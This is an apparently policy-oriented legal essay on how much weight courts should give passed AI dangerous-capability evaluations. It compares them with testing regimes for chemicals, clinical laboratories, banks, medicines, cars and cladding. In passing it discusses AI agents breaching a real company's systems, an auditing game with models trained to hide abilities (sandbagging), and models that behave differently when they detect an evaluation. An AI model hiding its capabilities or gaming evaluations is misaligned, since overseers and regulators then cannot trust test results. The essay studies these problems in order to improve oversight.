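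The breach is also better evidence of hacking ability than a score on an undefended practice network, because the agents got into a real company's live systems. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. A developer that learns of such an incident can't keep relying on a pass on an earlier evaluation without checking whether its own models could do the same.

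## Compare what other industries require before the law relies on a test

Regulators outside AI have long dealt with laboratories whose results disagree and testers whose income depends on the firms they test. In chemicals, clinical laboratories, banking and medicines, they require a test or tester to go through set procedures before the law relies on the result. They created several of these procedures because they had trusted results that turned out to be false or inconsistent.

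### Chemicals: inspected laboratories and validated methods

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It did about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all those done in private laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*. A visiting expert from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete safety data and fabricated records, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other firms.

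The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which took effect in June 1979. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, had registered some pesticides based on the laboratory's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting. The EPA announced its own version of the rules in 1983, soon after a court convicted three former laboratory officials of mail fraud and making false statements.

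Under Good Laboratory Practice, a study needs a written protocol, a named director, and a quality-assurance unit that is independent of the people running the study. The laboratory must archive its raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct the study. AI evaluations produce this kind of record almost automatically, because the software can log every prompt, command and answer. They mainly lack an inspector with a right to see the logs.

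A laboratory can follow these rules perfectly and still run a useless test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a separate procedure for deciding whether a test is any good. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) defines validation as establishing, for a particular purpose, that a test is reliable (its results agree within and between laboratories) and relevant (it correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest). The usual steps are:

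1. The test's designers explain what it measures, how that relates to the harm, and how to turn a measurement into a verdict.
2. Laboratories try the test on a small scale and improve the protocol.
3. Several laboratories use the final protocol to test the same reference chemicals, preferably under code so that staff don't know which is which.
4. Independent reviewers examine the results, with access to all the data.
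5. If the test performs well enough for its purpose, the OECD may adopt it as an official Test Guideline.

Some tests fail at the third step. In the 1990s, European researchers tried four animal-free methods for identifying chemicals that burn skin. Three laboratories applied each method to 60 coded chemicals, and only two of the methods met the criteria. One of the two that failed rarely classified a harmless chemical as corrosive, but it missed more than half of the corrosive ones. If a regulator had adopted it based on its designers' account, many corrosive chemicals would have passed.

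The OECD guidance also requires a description of a test's limits, and notes that some tests can identify active substances but not inactive ones. Dangerous-capability evaluations have much the same limit, since a model's success at a task is stronger evidence that it has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. Toxicologists generally use simple screening tests to decide what to test next, and the results alone may not be enough for a risk assessment.

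Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory used an OECD Test Guideline and followed Good Laboratory Practice. A Japanese regulator needn't repeat a German study, because the guideline prescribes a method meant to keep the study from measuring the wrong thing, and inspections give the regulator reason to believe that the laboratory followed that method and didn't invent the results. Each country still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough.

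Many older toxicity tests never went through formal validation. Regulators accept them because long use has shown what they can do. AI evaluations can't gain acceptance this way if new models make them obsolete within a year or two.

### Clinical laboratories: the same unknown samples for everyone

Good Laboratory Practice concerns how a laboratory works, while American law on clinical laboratories, which test patients' blood and other samples, also covers whether their results are correct. Congress passed the law in 1988, and the first regulations, in 1992, required laboratories doing moderately or highly complex tests to join an approved proficiency-testing programme, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

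Three times a year, the programme sends every laboratory a set of samples, usually five, without disclosing what they contain. Staff must handle them as they would a patient's sample, except that they can't send them to another laboratory, even if they would normally send a patient's sample out for confirmation. The Wadsworth Center, New York's public health laboratory, warns that a laboratory may lose its certificate if it discusses results with another laboratory before the deadline.

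Current federal rules treat a score below 80% as unsatisfactory for most tests, according to the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. Laboratories normally score zero if they don't take part. Two unsatisfactory scores in a row, or two out of three, count as unsuccessful performance. After a first unsuccessful performance, the government may order only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory hasn't shown that it is fixing the problem, or it has a poor record. After a repeat unsuccessful performance, the College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to stop testing patients for the substance involved, as Olson explains in the college's magazine.

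Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck. A laboratory that gets 90% of samples right will score below 80% on a set of five about 8% of the time. One that gets 60% right will still reach 80% about a third of the time. Over three rounds, the two-out-of-three rule flags the first laboratory about 2% of the time and the second about 74%.

An AI version would send several evaluators the same set of models. Some would have a known dangerous ability, some would lack it, and some would have been trained to hide it. The auditing game for sandbagging was close to one round of such a scheme. Its blue team would have scored 20% by the clinical standard, and then 40% after more work. The red team designed this research exercise to be difficult, and a routine scheme should include easier cases. But no evaluator has yet shown in a regular series of blind trials that it can tell dangerous models from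 harmless ones.

Such a scheme would be affordable. AISI's hacking tasks cost about $3,600 per model, so a round in which six laboratories each tested five models would cost just over $100,000, plus staff time and the cost of preparing the models. The laboratories would have to work separately, with the same budgets and staff as for real releases.

Penalties in the clinical scheme are narrow. The US CDC gives the example of a laboratory that measures cholesterol by three methods. If the laboratory fails on cholesterol, the sanction covers cholesterol testing by any method, but not every other test it offers. AI evaluators could likewise earn and lose recognition for hacking and biology separately, since competence at evaluating one is little evidence of competence at evaluating the other.

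### Banks: approved models that disagreed

Banks are the closest parallel to AI developers that test their own products. A bank must fund part of its business with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Since the 1990s, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has let banks use their own risk models, once approved, to calculate how much capital their trading requires. Capital is expensive, so banks have a reason to prefer models that produce low figures.

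The best-known measure is value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk is €10 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than €10 million on one trading day in 100.

In 2013, the Basel Committee asked 17 banks in nine countries to run models that their supervisors had approved on identical hypothetical portfolios. For the portfolio that combined all the positions in the main exercise, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million (*Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2013). For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation was between 24% and 30% of the mean.

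Supervisors multiply the models' results by a safety factor. This factor varied between countries, but using the same factor for every bank left the range unchanged. Most of the variation came from the banks' modelling choices. When the Committee recalculated value at risk with the same data period, scaling and percentile for every bank, the variation in that measure fell by about a third. The remaining variation came from differences in how the banks calculated past profits and losses on the portfolios. Results also tended to vary more for complex positions.

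The study measured potential disagreement on hypothetical portfolios, and the Committee didn't try to decide which bank was right. It also considered some variety in models desirable, because financial markets could become less stable if every bank used the same one. Variety can also help AI evaluators, since a team with a different scaffold may discover an ability that another team missed.

Disagreement still does harm. The Eurofi Magazine (2024) quotes the Committee's view that banks' risk calculations showed a "worrying degree of variability" at the peak of the 2007–08 financial crisis, and adds that investors eventually stopped believing banks' capital ratios.

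European supervisors now repeat the comparison every year. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, measures disagreement as

dispersion = (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)

where a quarter of the banks report less than Q₁ and a quarter report more than Q₃. Average dispersion was 14% for value at risk, down from 27% in the 2021 exercise. At 14%, Q₃ is about 1.3 times Q₁. For a more complex measure of losses from defaults and credit downgrades, dispersion was 43%, which makes Q₃ about 2.5 times Q₁, and it has hardly improved since 2021.

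Some disagreements had simple causes. The dispersion in banks' valuations of the foreign-exchange instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to record one type of contract. Regular comparisons among AI evaluators might also reduce disagreement quickly, for instance by settling how to count crashed attempts.

### Back-testing and the output floor

Banks can also compare their models' predictions with what happened. Each day, the bank checks whether its trading loss was bigger than the value at risk that its model had predicted. If so, the day counts as an exception. An accurate model at 99% confidence should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones, which determine the multiplier that supervisors apply to the bank's modelled risk:

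| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Suppose a bank's model predicts a value at risk of €10 million every day, and the bank loses more than that on six days out of 250. Those six exceptions put the bank in the amber zone and raise its multiplier from 1.5 to 1.76. A modelled risk of €100 million in the capital calculation then counts as €176 million instead of €150 million. The bank must document and explain each exception. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model.

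The zones reflect how often chance alone would produce each result. If losses on different days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250, and p is the true chance of an exception on any day. An accurate model (p = 1%) produces exactly six exceptions 2.7% of the time, while a model that underestimates the risk (p = 2%) produces exactly six 14.8% of the time. Six exceptions are therefore about five times as likely with the faulty model, which is good evidence against the bank's model but not proof.

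The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also gives the error rates for a simple pass mark. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject an accurate model 10.8% of the time and wrongly accept a faulty one (p = 2%) 43.9% of the time. Raising the cut-off to ten would almost eliminate wrongful rejections, but supervisors would then accept the faulty model 97% of the time, so the Committee rejected a single threshold. Most AI thresholds are still pass/fail, and nobody has published an equivalent table of errors for them.

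AI developers can't copy this method directly, because catastrophes are rare and too harmful to wait for 250 of them. But a regulator could retest models some time after release, using better elicitation that attackers could realistically have used in the meantime, and count how many passes no longer hold. Suppose a legislature assumed that at most 5% of passes were false, and a regulator retested 20. If that assumption were right, four or more passes would be overturned less than 2% of the time, so that result would show the assumption was too optimistic. If 20% of passes were false, four or more would be overturned about 59% of the time. An overturned pass wouldn't prove that the developer had been careless, but courts could use the running total to judge how much to trust later passes.

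The Basel Committee later limited how much a bank could gain from its own model. Clifford Chance's *What are the Basel 3.1 reforms?* traces the reforms the Committee agreed in 2017 and 2019 to concern that internal models had led to excessive differences between banks. Under one of these reforms, the output floor, a bank's figure for its total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from regulators' standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

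In AI, the equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards that each of the most capable models must have even if it passes its developer's own evaluation. A false pass would then do less damage. The drawback is that a developer whose model is harmless would also have to pay for the safeguards, just as a bank with an accurate model and an unusually safe portfolio may have to hold more capital than it needs.

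American regulators have proposed to reject the output floor for market risk and to end internal models for credit and operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. The Federal Reserve is due to vote on its final rules on 10 December 2026, Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

### Medicines: a plan fixed in advance and data open to the regulator

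Since 1962, American law has required a company that wants to sell a new drug to provide "substantial evidence" that it works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Under the FDA's regulations, such a study needs clearly stated objectives, a valid comparison with a control group, and suitable ways of selecting patients and assigning them to treatments. The company must limit bias among patients, observers and analysts, often by not telling any of them who got the drug. It must also use well-defined, reliable measures of the patients' response and analyse the results properly.

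The company sets out its main measure of success and its method of analysis in advance, because it could otherwise search the results for something favourable. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and the company tries 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An AI developer has similar freedom if it can choose the tasks, scaffold or threshold after seeing how the model performs. Hong and colleagues disclosed that they had devised the pooled analysis in their laboratory trial of novices late. A drug regulator would treat such an analysis as a reason for further research and wouldn't normally approve a drug based on it.

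A drug company can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design of an important trial before it starts. Once the trial has begun, the agency can abandon the agreement only if the company consents or a senior official identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. An AI regulator could offer developers a similar agreement on the attacker, the token budget and the threshold before a model finished training. Developers would know what they had to do, and a court would know that nobody had changed the threshold to suit the result. The agreement would need an exception for new elicitation methods, which may make a thorough plan inadequate within months.

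A drug trial that is too small or carelessly measured will often miss a real effect, leaving the company unable to sell the drug. By contrast, an AI developer passes if an evaluation is too weak to find a dangerous ability.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty when a company tries to show that a new drug works about as well as an existing one. If the trial finds no difference, both drugs may have worked, or neither. Under the FDA's regulations, the study report should therefore assess whether the trial could have detected a difference. AI evaluators could meet an equivalent requirement by running a positive control, a model known to have the ability, through the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget. If the control failed too, the new model's failure would be little evidence that it lacks the ability. For abilities that no existing model has, evaluators could ask a human specialist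 to complete the tasks with the same tools. Success would show that the tasks are possible, but not that the scaffold suits a model.

The FDA can check a company's summary against the underlying data. Applicants submit data on individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can repeat the analysis. Inspectors can visit trial sites and compare the submitted data with patients' original records, which investigators must generally keep for two years after approval. METR, by contrast, has had to negotiate with AI developers over what it can see and publish.

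Inspectors can miss fraud even when they have access to a company's data. Able Laboratories, an American drug manufacturer, passed several FDA inspections before inspectors uncovered large-scale falsification of its laboratory data in 2005, according to Chromatography Online (2025). The data came from quality tests on drugs, not clinical trials. Inspectors eventually found the fraud in the firm's electronic records, which the law allowed them to examine.

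### The conditions these industries share

Six conditions recur across the four industries, though no single industry fully meets all of them. AI evaluations partly meet two:

| Condition | Example from another industry | Do AI evaluations meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined method | A public OECD protocol with a decision rule; a drug trial's analysis plan | Partly. Developers describe their tests and thresholds, but usually choose both and can change them |
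| Known error | The Basel Committee's table of wrongful rejections and acceptances | No. Nobody knows how often a pass is false |
| Agreement between laboratories | OECD trials with coded chemicals; yearly comparisons of banks | No. Governments have run joint exercises, but too few laboratories took part to measure disagreement |
| Accredited testers | Clinical laboratories that can lose their certificates | No. Skilled outside evaluators exist, but the FRONTIER Act's licences are only a proposal |
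| Retained records | Archived raw data that inspectors can use to reconstruct a study | Partly. Software can log everything, but outsiders' access depends mostly on the developer |
| Checking against outcomes | A comparison of predicted and actual losses every trading day | No. Incidents sometimes expose a mistaken assessment, but nobody routinely retests models that passed |

The three conditions about error, agreement and outcomes matter most if a court is to presume that a pass is correct. Good records can't replace them, because a perfectly documented test may still miss half of all dangerous models.

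Developers can object that this comparison is unfair because other industries had decades to develop their procedures, and a chemical doesn't change while toxicologists study it. The OECD began with a workshop on validation principles in 1996 and published its full guidance nine years later. An AI test that took nine years to validate would be useless long before the validation was finished.

The objection is right about validating a fixed set of questions. But the programme for clinical laboratories sends them new samples in every round and checks whether they can still get the right answer. AI evaluators could likewise prove their competence on new models and new tasks several times a year. Banks' portfolios also change daily, so supervisors continually check the predictions of the banks' models. Even chemical regulators are adapting. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the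 validation of methods* describes a revision of the 2005 guidance that will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation, and the OECD has acknowledged that emerging technologies may need new ways of validating tests.

Some of the conditions are quick to meet. A developer could write down its analysis plan, keep its transcripts and run a positive control at its next release. Measuring disagreement between laboratories would take longer, but a first round with six evaluators and five models would take only months.

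Lack of time also doesn't make an unvalidated test more accurate. It may excuse a developer for using the best test available and help show that the developer was careful, but it is a poor reason for courts to presume that the result was right. Bank supervisors gave internal models legal weight years before comparing them systematically. In 2013 the Basel Committee published its figures on how much the models' results differed, and Britain doesn't intend to apply the new rules on internal models for market risk until January 2028, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). If a legislature gives AI evaluations too much weight now, correcting the mistake could take longer than validating the tests would have.

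## Compare what a pass is worth in other industries

Even in industries with validated tests, a manufacturer whose product passes may have to pay for the harm it causes. Whether it does depends on the statute and on how closely a government agency examined the product. Manufacturers have also designed products that do well in a known test but badly outside it.

### Compliance as evidence, and the exception for federal law

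American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not as a defence, and Congress wrote a similar rule into vehicle safety law. Under the United States Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law that includes negligence. A carmaker whose brakes meet the federal minimum can therefore still be liable for leaving out antilock brakes.

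Manufacturers have a stronger argument in preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Negligence is mostly state law, so federal law can override a negligence claim, and the claim then fails no matter how careless the manufacturer was.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court used preemption to limit the clause that preserves common-law claims. Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when the 1987 Honda Accord she was driving hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belts, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not including one. The federal standard required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some 1987 cars, starting with 10%.

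The Court rejected her claim by five votes to four. The Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of devices so that it could compare them, give carmakers time to solve safety and cost problems, and avoid a public backlash. A legal duty to install airbags in cars like Geier's would have undermined that plan. The Court read the clause to mean that compliance did not bring automatic immunity, but it did not think the clause let juries override a deliberate federal choice.

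The exception is narrow. A later version of the standard let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor* (2011), the Court still allowed a claim over a lap belt, because keeping that choice open was not an important aim of the regulation.

An AI developer might use the argument from Geier under the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require a single testing method. If an injured party claimed that the developer should have used a better elicitation method, the developer could reply that Congress wanted developers and verifiers to try different ones. That argument would probably fail under the July text, because leaving the choice of method open doesn't show that Congress wanted some developers to test less thoroughly, and the bill preserves generally applicable laws. The developer would have a better case if the new Under Secretary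 issued a rule explaining why a mixture of methods was safer.

### Medical devices: a quick check and a full review

A 1976 statute stops American states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied that clause in two cases against the manufacturer Medtronic, with opposite results.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor suspected a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead in 1982, less than two months after the company applied, because it was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. Such reviews took the agency an average of 20 hours. The FDA told Medtronic not to treat the decision as an endorsement of the lead's safety. In *Medtronic, Inc.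 v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims for negligence and strict liability go ahead.

In 1996, a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The FDA had given this device full premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to submit all the safety studies it knows of and describe the design and manufacturing in detail. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, 60 times as long as on an equivalence check. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that this approval barred the claims. The doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the limit on its label, which gave Medtronic another defence, but the Court didn't need to rely on it.

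The Court's explanation rested on what each review establishes, not on the number of hours. In an equivalence check, the FDA decides whether a device resembles an older one, which it may never have examined for safety. In a full review, the agency decides whether the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. If the device is approved, the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as the agency reviewed it. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by the equivalence route and gave full approval to only 32.

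Justice Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, argued that a jury sees only the harm from a more dangerous design, because the patients it helped aren't in court. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that even the most thorough review can miss a danger, and that Congress had given victims no other way to get compensation. Both points apply to AI. A jury that hears about one catastrophe will hear little about the people a model helped, and a review before release can't cover attacks nobody has thought of.

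The protection had two conditions. Patients could still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, and the manufacturer needed the agency's permission for changes that affected safety. AI developers would find the second condition burdensome. Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% two months after release, and under a rule like the one for approved devices, it would have needed permission first.

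### Approved labels on drugs and pesticides

New drugs also go through a demanding review, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court held that FDA approval did not protect Wyeth from liability for inadequate warnings. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected Wyeth's antinausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein and it reached an artery. Using a drip would have almost eliminated the risk. The FDA-approved label warned of gangrene but didn't specifically warn about direct injection into a vein. The trial judge told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate. The jury awarded $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for an earlier settlement.

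The Court upheld the verdict six to three. Congress had never passed a preemption clause for prescription drugs. FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without waiting for approval, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. There had also been at least 20 similar amputations. The trial court found that the FDA had still given no more than "passing attention" to the choice between direct injection and a drip, so approval of the whole label didn't show that anyone had considered this danger.

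An AI developer is in much the same position as Wyeth. It knows more about its model than any outside reviewer and can usually add a safeguard without asking permission. Even if a licensed verifier had approved the model, an injured party could ask whether the verifier had looked at the kind of attack that occurred.

The most recent ruling favoured the manufacturer. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Supreme Court overturned that verdict by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (25 June 2026), calling *Riegel* "dispositive". The pesticide statute bars states from adding to the federal labelling requirements. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause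 cancer, and Monsanto could not add the warning without the agency's approval.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. Federal law forbids a pesticide label that omits a necessary warning, and Jackson argued that Durnell's claim only enforced the same duty. She also objected that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy.

### Depth of review or wording of the statute?

| Case | What the federal government had done | Does a preemption clause reach the claim? | Outcome |
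|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | Quick check that the device resembled an older one | Only if federal law sets specific requirements for the device | Claim allowed |
| *Geier* | Deliberately set a mixture of safety devices; no review of the individual car | No, but the claim conflicted with federal policy | Claim barred |
| *Riegel* | Full review of the device | Yes | Claim barred |
| *Wyeth* | Full review of the drug and its label | No such clause for prescription drugs | Claim allowed |
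| *Durnell* | Review of the pesticide and its label | Yes, for labelling | Claim barred |

The two Medtronic cases best support the idea that deeper review brings more protection, because the same clause applied to both. The drug case is the best evidence against it, because Wyeth got no protection even though the FDA had reviewed Phenergan and approved its label.

The contrast between drugs and pesticides shows the role of statutory wording even more clearly. Durnell's lawyer argued that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA and that pesticide law should protect consumers at least as well as drug law does, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). That argument would have been powerful if depth of review decided these cases. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) instead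 stresses the text of the pesticide statute, which flatly prohibits states from imposing different labelling requirements.

The statute's wording therefore comes first. Congress has to say that federal requirements displace state ones, unless a claim would defeat a deliberate federal policy, as Geier's did. The depth of the agency's review then helps to decide whether it has imposed a requirement on the particular product. What the agency reviewed also matters. The EPA doesn't check whether a pesticide works when it approves the label, and in an earlier case the Court had let farmers sue over claims about effectiveness.

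No federal statute today bars negligence claims over an AI model's release, and no federal agency approves models the way the FDA approves high-risk devices. A developer that passes its own test therefore has neither kind of support, and the test may have involved less outside review than the 20 hours of review that failed to protect Medtronic. The FRONTIER Act would change little, because its verifiers are private and it preserves ordinary negligence claims.

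State legislatures can protect developers without preemption by changing their own negligence law. SB 3444 would have done so in Illinois without requiring anyone outside the company to examine the model. These cases would not have barred the bill, but it would have given a developer more protection for a test it chose itself than the Supreme Court gave Medtronic for an FDA clearance.

A legislature drafting a new shield should still care how thorough the agency's review is, because the agency's judgment will replace the jury's. It should also plan for the agency to be wrong, as the EPA was when it registered pesticides based on Industrial Bio-Test's data. In *Durnell*, the Court responded to the concern about new evidence by noting that manufacturers must report harmful effects, anyone can petition the EPA to cancel a registration, and the agency must review each registration every 15 years.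 An AI law would need similar provisions and a far shorter review interval, because a test can be obsolete within months.

### Volkswagen and the move to the road

American regulators certified Volkswagen's diesel cars because they met the limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, in laboratory tests. In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove two of the models on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They reported in May 2014 that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

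Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emissions controls only then. The company told regulators that technical problems were to blame for the high emissions and recalled the cars, but emissions stayed high. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its next models without an explanation. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software. An AI model that performs differently when it detects an evaluation would defeat a test in a similar way.

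The certificates were no defence, because American law already banned devices that defeat emissions controls. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a much larger settlement with owners and regulators. European approval didn't rule out liability either. In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, the EU's Court of Justice held that buyers must be able to claim compensation from a carmaker if an illegal defeat device in an approved car has caused them damage.

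The larger legal change was to the test. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers it would add tests under conditions they couldn't predict. The EU had been working on a road test since 2011 because researchers had noticed the gap between laboratory and road results. It began enforcing limits on the road in September 2017, starting with new types of car. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, and the road limit was initially 2.1 times that, or 168 milligrams. The EU later cut the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1.

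The generous early multiple reflects the fact that realistic tests are less exact. Traffic, weather and hills vary, so two road tests of the same car won't give quite the same result, and the equipment is less precise than a laboratory's. Europe accepted this and kept the laboratory test as well. AI regulators could likewise use both a repeatable set of tasks and a less predictable one.

The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car and drive it. Outsiders can send prompts to a released AI model, but they usually can't get the version that doesn't refuse requests, so they are less able to discover that a developer's test understated the model's abilities.

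### Cars strengthened on one side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test. A car traveling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. Many cars did badly at first, so carmakers strengthened them and the ratings improved.

In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had its top rating for protecting the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned the top rating on that side too. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches. Some of the cars had visible reinforcement only on the driver's side, while others looked the same on both sides and still performed differently.

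The carmakers hadn't cheated, and the driver's rating was accurate, but it was little evidence of how well the car protected someone in the next seat. The tester discovered this by changing one detail of its own test. AI evaluators could copy this inexpensive check by replacing the virus in a biology evaluation with a comparable one that the developer didn't expect, then seeing whether the safeguards still worked.

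No law changed, because the institute's tests are voluntary and federal standards don't require either version. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award for 2018 models. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned the top mark, so protecting both sides was feasible.

A carmaker that reinforced only the driver's side would be in a weak position in a negligence case, because it had shown that the precaution was available and affordable. Likewise, an AI developer that blocks only the dangerous requests in a known test has shown that it can block such requests, and will find it harder to explain why it didn't block similar ones.

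### Fire tests of walls that nobody built

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in insulation, mostly plastic foam, and then in aluminium panels with a flammable polyethylene core. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the manufacturers had manipulated fire tests and misled their customers.

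Arconic made the panels. Builders could rivet them flat to the wall or fold them into a box shape called a cassette, which was the form used at Grenfell. Arconic's tests had shown by 2005 that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels, but the company withheld those results from the body that certified the panels in Britain. The certificate let customers believe that the riveted panels' better result covered both forms.

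Celotex made most of the insulation. Under the official guidance, one way to use combustible insulation on a building taller than 18 metres was to pass a large fire test of the complete wall. Celotex's wall failed in early 2014. The company then added fire-resisting boards at critical points, and the new wall passed in May. The test report didn't mention the boards, and Celotex sold the insulation as suitable for tall buildings.

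Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, changed the product in 2006 but relied for years on a 2005 test of the old version. Walls containing the new version did very badly in later tests.

The inquiry also criticised the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, whose staff had advised customers on how to meet the test's criteria. Arconic denies selling an unsafe product or misleading anyone, and Celotex says the wall it had described met the safety criteria in a later independent test.

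Nobody outside the industry pieced together the full story until after the fire, when the inquiry could compel companies to hand over internal emails and test records. In the summer of 2017, the government tested seven combinations of panels and insulation, and four failed. The laboratory had to stop the test of the combination most like Grenfell's in less than nine minutes. The standard test could therefore detect the danger when the test wall matched the building's.

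In December 2018 England banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats and some other buildings taller than 18 metres, so passing the large fire test no longer made such materials acceptable on those buildings. The Building Safety Act 2022 made manufacturers liable if a misleading statement about a construction product, a breach of product rules or an inherent defect helped make a home unfit to live in. Claims over cladding can reach back 30 years.

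An AI developer's test report can mislead in the same ways even if every score in it is accurate. It may describe a version of the model that the developer later changed, fail to mention that a safeguard was active during the test, or omit an earlier run that the model failed. A court that relies on a pass should therefore ask for every run of the evaluation and a record of which safeguards were active, and compare the tested model with the one that caused the harm.

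## Weigh a passed test as a court would

American courts have rarely had to decide what a passed dangerous-capability evaluation proves about a developer's care. A hypothetical release, based on the earlier example of the hospital and the worm, can show how a judge and jury might approach the question under current law.

Before the release, the developer had its model make ten attempts to break into a simulated hospital network. All ten failed, and the developer recorded a pass. In several attempts, the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens. An engineer proposed a second test with a larger token budget, a different scaffold and prior training on a correct demonstration. It would have cost $0.5 million, including the delay. A manager rejected the proposal because of the launch date, and the developer released the model without its strongest cyber safeguards. Five months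 later, a criminal used the model to write a worm that destroyed $1 billion of equipment in hospitals across the country. One of the hospitals, in a different state from the developer, sues it for negligence in a federal court, which applies state negligence law but federal rules of evidence.

### Whether the jury hears the result

The developer wants an expert to testify that its model could not have carried out this attack. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the developer must first persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. The rule-makers spelled out this burden in December 2023 because many judges had been admitting weakly reasoned testimony and leaving juries to evaluate it.

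The Supreme Court explained how to judge the reliability of expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of published data, while more than 30 published studies had found no link between the drug and birth defects in humans. The lower courts had excluded the testimony because the experts' methods lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court sent the case back and made general acceptance one of five factors, none of them decisive. In 1999 it extended the approach to engineers and other technical experts, who would include AI evaluators.

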